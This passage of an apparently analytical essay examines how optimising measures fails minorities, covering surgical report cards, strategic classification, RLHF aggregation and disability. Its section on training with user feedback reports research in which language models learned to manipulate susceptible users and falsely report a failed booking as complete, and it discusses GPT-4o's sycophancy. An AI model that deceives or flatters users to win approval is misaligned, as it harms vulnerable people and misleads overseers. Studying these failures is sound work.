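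A surgeon can often see risks that this adjustment misses. Suppose she has 100 ordinary patients, of whom 2 will die, as the state's formula predicts. Ten frail patients then ask for surgery. Four of them will die without it and 2 with it, but the formula predicts only 1.2 deaths among them. If she operates, she will have 4 deaths where the formula predicts 3.2, and will look 25 per cent worse than expected. If she refuses, two more people will die, but her record will still match the prediction.

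*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) gives two further reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients, even when the formula includes everything they know about the patient. A weak surgeon may do almost as well as a good one on healthy patients, so she can hide her weakness by treating only them. A surgeon who fears ruining her reputation more than she values improving it will also avoid patients whose results are hard to predict, even if the formula is right on average.

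Surgeons choose their patients, which makes this hard to measure. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed people who had had heart attacks, because hospitals generally admit them as emergencies and can't easily select them. They used the records of elderly patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending in the year before treatment, and checked this measure against days spent in hospital.

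Spending can understate the needs of people who get less care, as it did in the health-cost algorithm. This is less of a problem here, because a constant bias cancels out when researchers compare changes over time.

Bypass patients in the two states became healthier than bypass patients elsewhere, by 2.4 to 5.3 per cent depending on the measure and the assumed starting date, but heart-attack patients did not. A heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 per cent, but only healthier patients received the extra operations. Use of angioplasty, which widens the artery with a balloon, fell for both healthy and sick patients.

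The additional surgery had no measurable benefit for healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

Under the report cards, the one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to a healthier mix of patients. Judged by this rate alone, the report cards would have looked like a success, but it no longer included the people who had been refused an operation.

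When the researchers used only neighbouring states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. The data cover at most the first four years of report cards, so they would miss any later improvement in surgeons' skills. One benefit of report cards was that teaching hospitals, which the researchers took to be better on average, treated a larger share of the most severely ill patients.

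Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital could still refuse to operate on a frail heart-attack patient, but if she then died, her death would count against the hospital.

### The cost of conforming

Some organisations turn nobody away but publish criteria that are harder for some people to meet. Suppose an employer uses software that scores video interviews partly on eye contact. Most applicants can prepare in an evening, but an autistic applicant who finds eye contact distressing may need weeks of rehearsal to get the same score, and may be exhausted after every interview. The employer's scores don't record the extra rehearsal or the exhaustion.

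Computer scientists study such situations under the name strategic classification. An institution announces a rule $f$, which gives 1 to applicants it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. A person with features $x$ can pay a cost $c(x, x')$ to present features $x'$ instead. If acceptance is worth 1 to her, she chooses $x'$ to maximise

$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

so she will pay up to 1 to get in. In the basic model, the payment changes what the institution sees but not how well qualified she is.

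A university might want applicants with an ability of at least 60 but see only their test scores. Without coaching, an applicant's score equals their ability. Coaching raises the score and leaves ability unchanged. If coaching costs 0.05 a point, applicants will buy up to 20 points. A cut-off of 60 would then admit people with abilities as low as 40, so the university moves the cut-off to 80. It now admits exactly the applicants it wants, but an applicant with an ability of 65, who would have got in without paying if nobody bought coaching, has to pay 0.75 for 15 points.

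Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost of this kind the social burden. It is the least that a qualified person must pay to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; \text{qualified}\Big]$$

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves, within its model, that when an institution makes its rule stricter to guard against strategic behaviour, any gain in the institution's utility comes with a greater social burden. For example, if qualified applicants' abilities are spread evenly from 60 to 100, raising the cut-off from 60 to 80 increases their average burden from 0 to 0.25.

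The burden can also fall unequally. If coaching costs poorer applicants 0.20 a point, perhaps because they have to give up paid work to attend, their average burden at the cut-off of 80 is 1, four times as high. Milli and colleagues found a similar gap in a case study of credit scores, where a stricter threshold put a greater burden on creditworthy Black applicants than on creditworthy white ones.

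At 0.20 a point, poorer applicants will buy at most 5 points. No single cut-off now works for both groups:

| Cut-off | Richer applicants get in from an ability of | Poorer applicants get in from an ability of |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | 60 |
| 72 | 52 | 67 |
| 80 | 60 | 75 |

With a cut-off of 65, the university admits unqualified richer applicants, and with a cut-off of 80, it rejects qualified poorer ones. Any cut-off in between does both. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows more generally that when one group faces higher costs to raise its scores, the institution's best rule wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some members of the other. Separate cut-offs of 80 for richer applicants and 65 for poorer ones would remove both errors here, but the university would have to know who could afford coaching,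 and the law might forbid it to treat the two groups differently.

Hu and colleagues find that subsidising the poorer applicants to remedy this can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the university refuses to turn away any qualified applicant and, subject to that, admits as few unqualified ones as it can. It starts with a cut-off of 65. A subsidy then lowers the price of coaching for poorer applicants from 0.20 to about 0.07 a point, so they will buy up to 15 points, and the university can raise the cut-off to 75 without turning away anyone qualified.

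The same poorer applicants get in as before, those with abilities of 60 or more. One with an ability of 63 used to buy 2 points for 0.40 and now has to buy 12 for 0.80. A richer applicant with the same ability pays 0.60 instead of 0.10, and richer applicants with abilities from 45 to 54 no longer get in. Only the university benefits, provided the subsidy doesn't cost it too much, because it admits fewer unqualified people.

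The subsidy does harm in this example because the university can raise its standard once people are better able to meet it. If it had kept its cut-off at 65, every poorer applicant who needed coaching would have paid less, so the example doesn't show that subsidies usually backfire. Real coaching may also teach something. If so, part of the cost buys ability, and the social burden overstates the loss.

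### Changing what people want

A system can also raise its score by changing the people who provide it. Suppose a news app measures how satisfied a reader is each day. She gains 3 units of satisfaction from a day of careful reporting and loses 1 from a day of conspiracy theories, but after five days of conspiracy theories she would start to enjoy them and gain 10 units a day. Over 30 days, careful reporting would give her 90 units. Conspiracy theories would give her 245, because she would lose 5 units in the first five days and gain 250 in the other 25. A system that planned a month ahead would show her conspiracy theories, even though the month would be worth −30 units by her original tastes.

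Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalise this problem. Standard models assume that one fixed function $R$ describes what a person wants. In theirs, the function depends on her preferences $\theta_t$ at time $t$, which the system's earlier actions may have influenced. A system that scores each moment by the preferences she has at that moment maximises

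$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the action. It can make this sum larger by doing what she wants or by moving $\theta_t$ towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Designers who assume that preferences never change may therefore reward influence without noticing.

One response is to make the system short-sighted. A news app that optimised only for today would choose careful reporting on the first day, because it scores 3 and conspiracy theories score −1, and would do the same every day after. Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon only partly helps. If the reader had liked conspiracy theories slightly more than careful reporting from the start, a short-sighted app would have shown her the conspiracy theories and changed her tastes as a side effect.

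They also compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise when preferences can change. Each one either allows some influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. For instance, scoring the whole month by the reader's original tastes would stop the app from creating a taste for conspiracy theories, but the app would also ignore an interest in chemistry that she developed on her own.

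### Finding the susceptible users

The problem is a practical one for chatbots because developers can train them on users' reactions. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to produce outputs that score highly under a learned model of human judgements. These judgements have often come from paid raters, but thumbs-up ratings from users are cheaper and more plentiful.

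In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models, mainly a small version of Meta's Llama 3, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like support, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. In each setting, some of the users would approve of harmful or dishonest replies.

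The models reliably learned to produce such replies. In the booking conversations, for example, a model told the user that a failed booking had gone through. When the researchers then reduced the share of susceptible users to 2 per cent, the models learned to recognise these users from their messages and manipulated them, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

Training can favour manipulation even when only 2 per cent of users are susceptible to it. Suppose honest replies win approval from 60 per cent of all users, and manipulative replies from 90 per cent of susceptible users but only 10 per cent of the rest. Manipulating everybody would reduce average approval to 11.6 per cent, but manipulating only the susceptible users would raise it from 60 to 60.6 per cent. Training favours that small improvement as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

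A developer who watched average approval would hardly notice the change. Reading a random sample of 100 conversations might not help much either, since about 13 per cent of such samples would contain no susceptible user.

To counter the manipulation, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the process and had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. Each measure helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. Training still rewards any manipulation that the filtering model fails to recognise. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the problem.

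The experiment is limited because the researchers decided in advance which users would reward bad behaviour, while real people may be less consistent or may regret their approval later. It shows that training can find susceptible users when they exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

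OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had given positive results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of those results.

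This is the company's own diagnosis, and outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't establish that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people, as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. But a chatbot that flatters everyone can still do the most damage to a few people, because an agreeable reply that is harmless to someone asking about a poem is dangerous to someone thinking of stopping her medication.

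In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Both shares are far below the 2 per cent in the experiment, so it is uncertain whether training could single out groups this small. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

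*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion, so a developer who trained on those ratings without correcting for this would risk making the problem worse.

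### With a perfect measure

Better measurement would stop much of the avoidance by surgeons. The surgeon in the example would gain nothing by refusing the ten frail patients if a formula predicted every patient's risk correctly and there were enough cases to average out bad luck. But the pupil at 20 will still get no help, however accurate his test score is, as long as the school's goal is the number of passes. A growth target would help him only if he learned as fast as the others.

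If the university could observe ability directly, applicants would have no reason to buy coaching. But a burden would remain wherever an ideal requires a real change in people. If the employer wants staff who make eye contact, rather than using it as a sign of confidence, a perfect measure of eye contact would not help the autistic applicant.

Falsely reporting a booking raises the score only because the user's approval is a poor measure of whether she has a booking. The reader who comes to enjoy conspiracy theories is harder to protect, because she really is more satisfied at the end of the month. An app that measured her satisfaction perfectly would still score higher by changing her. Calling this a harm requires a view about which version of her wishes should count, and measuring her satisfaction can't settle that.

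## Systems fitted to the typical person

Suppose a company has to choose one setting, from 0 to 10, for how formally its chatbot writes to all its users. It asks all hundred of them what they want, and ninety say 2 and ten say 8. The company measures each user's error as the square of the difference between the setting and her answer. The average error is lowest at 2.6, the mean of the answers. Each of the ninety then has an error of 0.36, and each of the ten has an error of 29.16.

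The ten lose out because there are few of them. The data include everyone, unlike the care agency's data, which left out Rosa, and nobody has gamed the measure. At 2.6, a slight increase in formality would help each of the ten nine times as much as it would hurt each of the ninety, but there are nine times as many people to hurt, so the average can't improve.

The company could minimise the largest error instead. The setting would then be 5, which no user asked for, and everyone would have an error of 9. The average error would nearly triple, from 3.24.

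Squaring the errors favours the minority because it gives extra weight to large errors. If the company used the unsquared distance, the best setting would be 2, the median answer, and would stay at 2 until the minority made up half of the users.

### When badly served users leave

A user with a large error may stop using the chatbot. If five of the ten leave and the company recalculates the setting, it falls to about 2.32 and the error of the five who stay rises to 32.3. The average error among the remaining users falls from 3.24 to 1.80, which appears as an improvement in the company's figures, and it reaches zero once all ten have left.

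Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this feedback. They had in mind systems such as speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with minority accents and learn from whoever keeps using them. If $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in one round of training, the number in the next round is

$$\lambda_k \, \nu(R_k) + b_k$$

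where $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of users who stay when they face that error, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

A system can come to favour one group even when the groups start out equal. In one example, half the users want −1 and half want 1, and the system has to give everyone the same number. An answer of 0 treats the two halves identically, but this balance is unstable if the fraction who stay is $e^{-R_k}$. A few extra users on one side pull the answer towards them, so they become more likely to stay and the others more likely to leave, until the system serves only one side. In a simulated classification task that began with 1,000 users in each of two groups, random fluctuations were enough to start this process, and after 500 rounds one group supplied almost no data.

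The drift depends on users being able to leave. People who have no alternative, such as applicants for a state benefit, still make up the same share of the data, but the system continues to make large errors about them.

### Training for a less favourable mix of users

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error for the mix of users in the data. DRO minimises the average error for the least favourable mix within a certain distance of that one:

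$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \,:\, D(Q \| P) \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's settings, $\ell(\theta; Z)$ is the error on a user's request $Z$, $P$ is the mix in the data, $Q$ is an alternative mix, and $r$ limits the distance $D$ between them. For the chatbot, the least favourable mix gives more weight to the ten users who want formality, and the best setting depends on how much extra weight the company allows:

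| Most weight the ten can receive | Best setting | Error for each of the 90 | Error for each of the 10 | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (their real share) | 2.6 | 0.36 | 29.16 | 3.24 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 3.24 | 17.64 | 4.68 |
| 50% or more | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It sets a threshold, ignores errors below it and penalises the squares of the amounts above it, so it focuses on anyone with a large error. A company with no record of its users' accents can therefore use it, and only has to decide on the smallest group it wants to protect. If that group's share is $\alpha$, the paper sets $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$ and proves that the error under the least favourable mix is then at least as large as the average error of any group of that size or larger. Reducing the error under the least favourable mix therefore lowers the upper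 limit on each such group's average error.

To test DRO with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They varied the proportion of each dialect and trained an ordinary system and a DRO system on every mix. A thousand crowd workers then each used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

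The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70 to 85 per cent, while the other group's figures fell slightly. Because retention was simulated and the workers may not have spoken the dialect they were typing, the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how quickly real users would leave.

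DRO can also treat bad data as a neglected minority. If a typing error records one of the ten users as wanting 80 instead of 8, the mean rises only to 3.32, but the setting that minimises the largest error becomes 41, far off the scale. Statisticians usually protect a system from such records by discarding outliers, whereas DRO gives outliers more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether one method could both protect minorities and resist bad data. They advised against using their method for loans or admissions, because the people it identifies may not be those who have suffered discrimination. They also took no position on whether the worst-off group ought to have priority.

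### One reward model for many raters

Chatbot developers face the same choice when they use RLHF. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply $y$ a score $r(y)$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of raters always prefer a warm reply and 20 per cent always prefer a brief one. A single reward model fits these data best by predicting that a rater will prefer the warm reply with probability 0.8, although each rater's own probability is either 0 or 1. The model therefore scores the warm reply 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) higher than the brief one.

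The developer next trains the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from its original behaviour. If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, it will end up giving the warm one $4^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the brief one. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the brief reply in 20 per cent of conversations. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about once in a million, so optimisation almost eliminates what the minority wanted even though the reward model correctly represented the minority's size.

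Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on what a group loses when a chatbot is trained on a merged reward model instead of the group's own:

$$\text{loss} \ge \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64 \beta^2 L_\pi} \cdot \frac{\epsilon \, (1 - \eta)}{D^2}$$

The group's share of the feedback is $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups. The remaining symbols describe the training process and the features the reward model uses. The paper calls this an impossibility result, because the limit is above zero whenever the group's preferences are distinctive enough. The result doesn't show that the loss is large. Cutting a group's share from 20 to 1 per cent raises the factor $1 - \eta$ only from 0.8 to 0.99, so the limit depends mostly on how distinctive the group's preferences are. The proof also assumes that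 rewards are a weighted sum of features.

The proposed remedy first sorts raters into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. An algorithm assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats. Then each step of the chatbot's training identifies the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

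In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 per cent of the simulated feedback favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while the new method produced short positive ones. The new method could satisfy both groups because neither cared about the other's criterion, so ordinary RLHF was neglecting the minority for very little gain. This solution isn't available for the ninety and the ten who disagree about formality, because their preferences conflict.

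A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When two groups were equally common in the data, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 66.8 per cent accuracy and the other's with 70.4 per cent. At a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 71.6 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than chance. For the same two preferences, the chatbot trained with the new method beat the original Tulu2-7B in 57.5 per cent of comparisons judged by one group's preferences and 60 per cent judged by the other's. A chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent, respectively.

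In that comparison, the minority gained without any loss to the majority. But the test had only 50 prompts, GPT-4 also judged the results, and the sorting algorithm had the easy task of separating two groups of equal size. It is also hard to decide which group has the lowest reward, because comparisons between replies reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every score in one group's model would change none of its predictions but could make the other group look worse off. The raters' choices can't determine how to put different groups' rewards on one scale, so the method needs a convention for doing so.

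### A study of preference averaging from 2026

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, isolated the step of merging raters' preferences. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers compared one reward model for all raters with three models, each trained on a cluster of similar raters.

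Separate models raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, and concludes that averaging lets majorities dominate. But each group had 20 raters, so differences in group size can't explain the result. The single model was also less accurate than guessing, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. The experiment does show that one simple model can fail when equally large groups want incompatible things. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the study as diagnostic and acknowledge that its controlled data limit how far the results generalise. They used the reward models to score replies, but not to train a chatbot.

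### What released models do

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about chatbots that people actually use. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between replies that expressed different values, such as secular or traditional values, and self-expression or security. The researchers put the same requests to 21 language models.

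People in every country varied widely, with the largest number near the middle. The models' English replies clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, in a region that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. So the models were not fitted even to the typical participant. The exact percentage depends on how a language model classified the replies, and its labels agreed with human labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The models leaned less strongly towards that end in other languages.

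This uniformity also affects the data for the next model. Developers usually ask raters to choose between replies that a model has generated, and 60 to 80 per cent of sets of four contained no traditional reply or none that stressed security. A rater who would have preferred such a reply can't choose it, so her preference never enters the data and better aggregation can't recover it. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four replies representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, so the models could produce such replies but seldom did by default.

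Different reward models tend to favour the same groups of people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared answers scored highly by seven open-source reward models with American survey responses from 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). They matched Southerners with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme politics worst. Prompting a model to favour a particular group didn't correct this. These models are older than those now in use, and scoring survey answers differs from holding a conversation, so it isn't surprising that the favoured group differs from the one in Zhang and colleagues' study.

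An overall bias score can hide such patterns, just as an average error can. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and examined five closely. Leading models preferred replies that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but stereotypical replies about gender and professions. These preferences cancelled out, so the overall score was near zero.

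### Disabled people and the limits of grouping

Sorting people into groups helps only if the members of each group need similar things. Suppose 90 people want a screen brightness of 5 and another ten have low vision. Five of the ten need a brightness of 9 to make out the text, while the other five need 1 because they find strong light painful. The average for the low-vision group is 5, the same as for everybody else. A company that identified the group perfectly and gave it its own setting would choose 5 again, and each of the ten would have a squared error of 16.

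Systems fitted to the typical person often fail disabled people in different ways. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's estimate that 1.3 billion people, about 16 per cent of the world's population, have a significant disability. (The title comes from crip theory, which reclaims a slur to question ideas of normality.) Even people with the same condition run into different failures. When someone stutters mainly by repeating sounds, automatic captions may contain words she never said. When someone's stutter blocks his speech, a voice assistant may cut him off during the silence. Making the assistant wait longer would help with the second problem but not the first.

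DRO avoids group labels, but it needs a smallest group size, and the protection weakens as that size shrinks. The formula for the distance $r$ gives 81 for a group that makes up a tenth of users and nearly a million for one that makes up a thousandth. A distance that large also admits mixes made up mostly of faulty records, and a person with a rare combination of impairments may look much like a faulty record.

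More data would solve only part of the problem, because designers also decide what counts as a correct answer. Tang and colleagues argue that they often take an able-bodied person as the standard. Navigation aids for blind people, for example, commonly treat the widest open space as the best route because it has the fewest obstacles. But many blind people use objects along the way as cues, which an open space lacks. An aid could therefore meet its objective perfectly and still choose the worse route for them.

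The labels in training data can reflect the same assumption. When people who stutter checked a widely cited collection of stuttered speech, they disagreed with the existing labels in more than a quarter of the clips. They considered breathing, tone and speed as well as audible repetitions. Training a system on more clips labelled in the original way would make it better at reproducing the judgments of people who don't stutter.

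In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) trace such choices to the definition of disability. They imagine an AI system that reviews evidence for a benefits claim. Under the medical model, disability is a condition a person has, so the system looks for diagnoses that meet the criteria. Under the social model, disability arises between a person and her surroundings, so it looks for things she can't do and the barriers that stop her. Under the relational model, which also treats disability as a matter of political power and relationships, it looks for gaps in her support.

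A claimant with severe arthritis may struggle in any job that requires her to move around but lack a diagnosis that meets the formal criteria. A system built on the medical model would reject her however accurately it read her records, while one built on the social model might accept her. Someone whose diagnosed chronic pain is well controlled by medication could be accepted by the first system and rejected by the second. Newman-Griffis and colleagues don't recommend any one of the three models as sufficient, and their systems are hypothetical. They discuss where an error can originate but not how often real systems make it.

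### Sharing and personalising

Serving the majority may still be right when people have to share something. Moving the chatbot's formality from 2.6 to 5 reduces the total error of the ten by about 202 but increases that of the ninety by about 778. The ninety could reasonably object to a style they dislike when it is still 3 points from what the ten want. Fitting a system to the centre also does not always disappoint people further out. In *Lessons Without Borders* (2026), a study of the morals that people and language models draw from stories, the models' answers varied less between languages than people's did, but readers from different cultures preferred the models' answers to people's in every condition.

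The study warns against treating this preference as evidence that the models represent those cultures. Two of the models were, on average, closer to individual people's answers than people were to one another, as one would expect of something near the centre. The chatbot set at 2.6 has the same property, with an average squared distance of 3.24 from a user, compared with 6.48 between two users picked at random, but it still serves the ten badly.

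A better reply to the objection is that the chatbot's users don't have to share a setting. If each chooses her own, the error falls to zero for everyone. The low-vision users can also adjust their own screens. Personalisation could also settle a disagreement described in *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research found that autistic people tend to prefer less human-like chatbots and robots, while human-like ones may please other users more. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build human-like AI, and nearly all had overlooked what others might learn from their designs about how people ought to communicate.

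Personalisation has its own drawbacks, including for the people it is meant to help. Tang and colleagues point out that a disabled user often has to supply recordings or images before a system adapts to her, while a typical user can start at once. A system that adapts to individuals can also learn which of them are easy to manipulate, as the models trained on simulated users' approval did.

Developers can spare users some of this work by personalising for groups, but each group then has its own typical member. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each country. It drops comparisons on which the country agrees with a general reward model and gives less weight to preferences that diverge from it, because very large disagreements might make the country's model too biased. This weighting may remove noise, but it may also reduce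 the influence of the people the general model serves worst.

Some conflicts remain however much information a system has about each person. If the ten low-vision users meet in one room, half need bright light and half can't bear it. In a video call, blind participants may want their cameras off for privacy, while deaf participants may want to see faces. Software can give each participant different captions, but it can't both hide a blind participant's face and show it to a deaf colleague.

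## Ideals that rank people and their use of resources

Suppose a music school can measure musical achievement perfectly, on a scale from 0 to 100, and has ten lessons to give. Its best pianist scores 90 and would gain 1 point per lesson, while a beginner scores 10 and would gain 3. Everyone agrees on what good playing is, but the school must still decide how much weight to give each pupil's achievement, and perfectionists disagree about that.

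### Whose excellence counts

The most extreme form of perfectionism is the "superman" version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes as giving absolute weight to the excellence of a few great men, such as Socrates or Goethe, and none to anyone else's. Philosophers often attribute this view to Friedrich Nietzsche. Rawls found it in some of Nietzsche's writings, and Thomas Hurka reads him as favouring "maximax", the rule of choosing whatever raises the greatest individual highest. A school that followed this rule would give the pianist all ten lessons, unless the lessons could make the beginner even better than him.

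A milder view counts everybody's achievements but gives greater ones extra weight. If the value of an achievement is its square, a rise from 9 to 10 adds 19 and a rise from 99 to 100 adds 199. Ten lessons would take the pianist from 90 to 100, which adds 1,900, or the beginner from 10 to 40, which adds 1,500. The pianist therefore gets all ten, although the beginner would have gained three times as many points. (The encyclopedia calls this version "prioritarian", which is confusing, because prioritarians in the usual sense favour the worse off.)

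Other perfectionists count equal gains equally, so that a rise from 9 to 10 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 99 to 100. The beginner then gets the lessons, because she gains more from them. If she learned more slowly than the pianist, she would get none:

| Beginner's gain per lesson | Only the greatest counts | Achievement squared | Equal gains count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Pianist | Pianist | Pianist |
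| 3 points | Pianist | Pianist | Beginner |
| 5 points | Pianist | Beginner | Beginner |

In the top row, the beginner is in the same position as Ana. Counting equal gains equally removes the bias towards people who have already achieved a lot, but not the bias towards people who gain quickly.

Thomas Nagel gives a reason for giving greater achievements extra weight. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that fostering the best is just as important for a society as spreading what is "merely good enough". He thinks a society can do this only by making use of natural inequalities, encouraging specialisation and accepting that some people will accomplish more than others. In his view, no acceptable egalitarianism would let the finest cooking or the most beautiful houses disappear because not everyone can have them. This is a good argument against a school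 that never trains anyone to concert standard, but it doesn't settle how many beginners' lessons one concert pianist is worth, which depends entirely on the size of the extra weight.

Giving extra weight to the best things also bears on Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" in population ethics, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Suppose an excellent life scores 100 and a life barely worth living scores 1. With equal weights, 101 of the poor lives outweigh one excellent life. If the scores are squared, it takes 10,001. Any finite weight only raises the number needed, so a perfectionist who wants to avoid the conclusion altogether has to give the best things absolute priority over lesser ones. That is hard to accept, because seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque but isn't infinitely better.

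### Rawls's objection

Rawls objected to perfectionism as a principle for organising society. He asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", where they don't know who they will be or what talents and ideals they will have. Rawls thought they would reject a public standard of excellence, because they might lose religious or other liberties for the sake of an ideal they turned out not to share. Many of his followers conclude that the state should be neutral between ideals of the good life.

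In his lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) questioned the thought experiment. He said it was very unclear what people would choose in such a position, and doubted that a prudent choice made in ignorance is a sound basis for moral judgments in real life.

Rawls may also have defined perfectionism too narrowly, as maximising excellence in art, science and culture and giving special claims to people whose gifts fit them for higher activities. According to *Perfectionism* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, a perfectionist can instead value the development of human powers in any sphere, aim for an adequate level rather than a maximum, and value each person's achievements equally. Such an egalitarian perfectionist doesn't give the pianist a special claim. She still needs a public standard of what counts as achievement, so Rawls's worry about liberty also applies to her.

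### Protecting people who achieve less

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four ways to make perfectionism egalitarian. Baruch Spinoza held that one person's gain in the most important goods, such as understanding, doesn't come at another's expense and may even help them. If the pianist's lessons worked equally well with the beginner in the room, the school wouldn't have to choose between them. T. H. Green, a nineteenth-century philosopher, held that inequality stunts everyone, including the rich, because people can fully realise their powers only in a society of rough equals. A perfectionist can also count equal gains equally, whoever makes them, and predict that a fairly equal distribution will produce the largest total. Or she can admit that her ideal favours inequality and limit it with a separate principle, for example that every pupil must get at least three lessons.

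Only the separate principle protects the beginner regardless of the facts. Lessons compete for a teacher's time, and in Ana's class the largest total came from a very unequal distribution. Green's claim may be true of whole societies but not of a particular school.

If the school aims for an adequate level and tries to get as many pupils as possible to 60, it has the same incentive for triage as schools judged on pass rates. Hurka also objects that a person with extraordinary potential who stops at an adequate level hasn't achieved perfection in any plausible sense. This objection is stronger if perfection means developing human nature to the full than if it means having goods such as friendship and knowledge, since a successful life may need only a certain amount of each.

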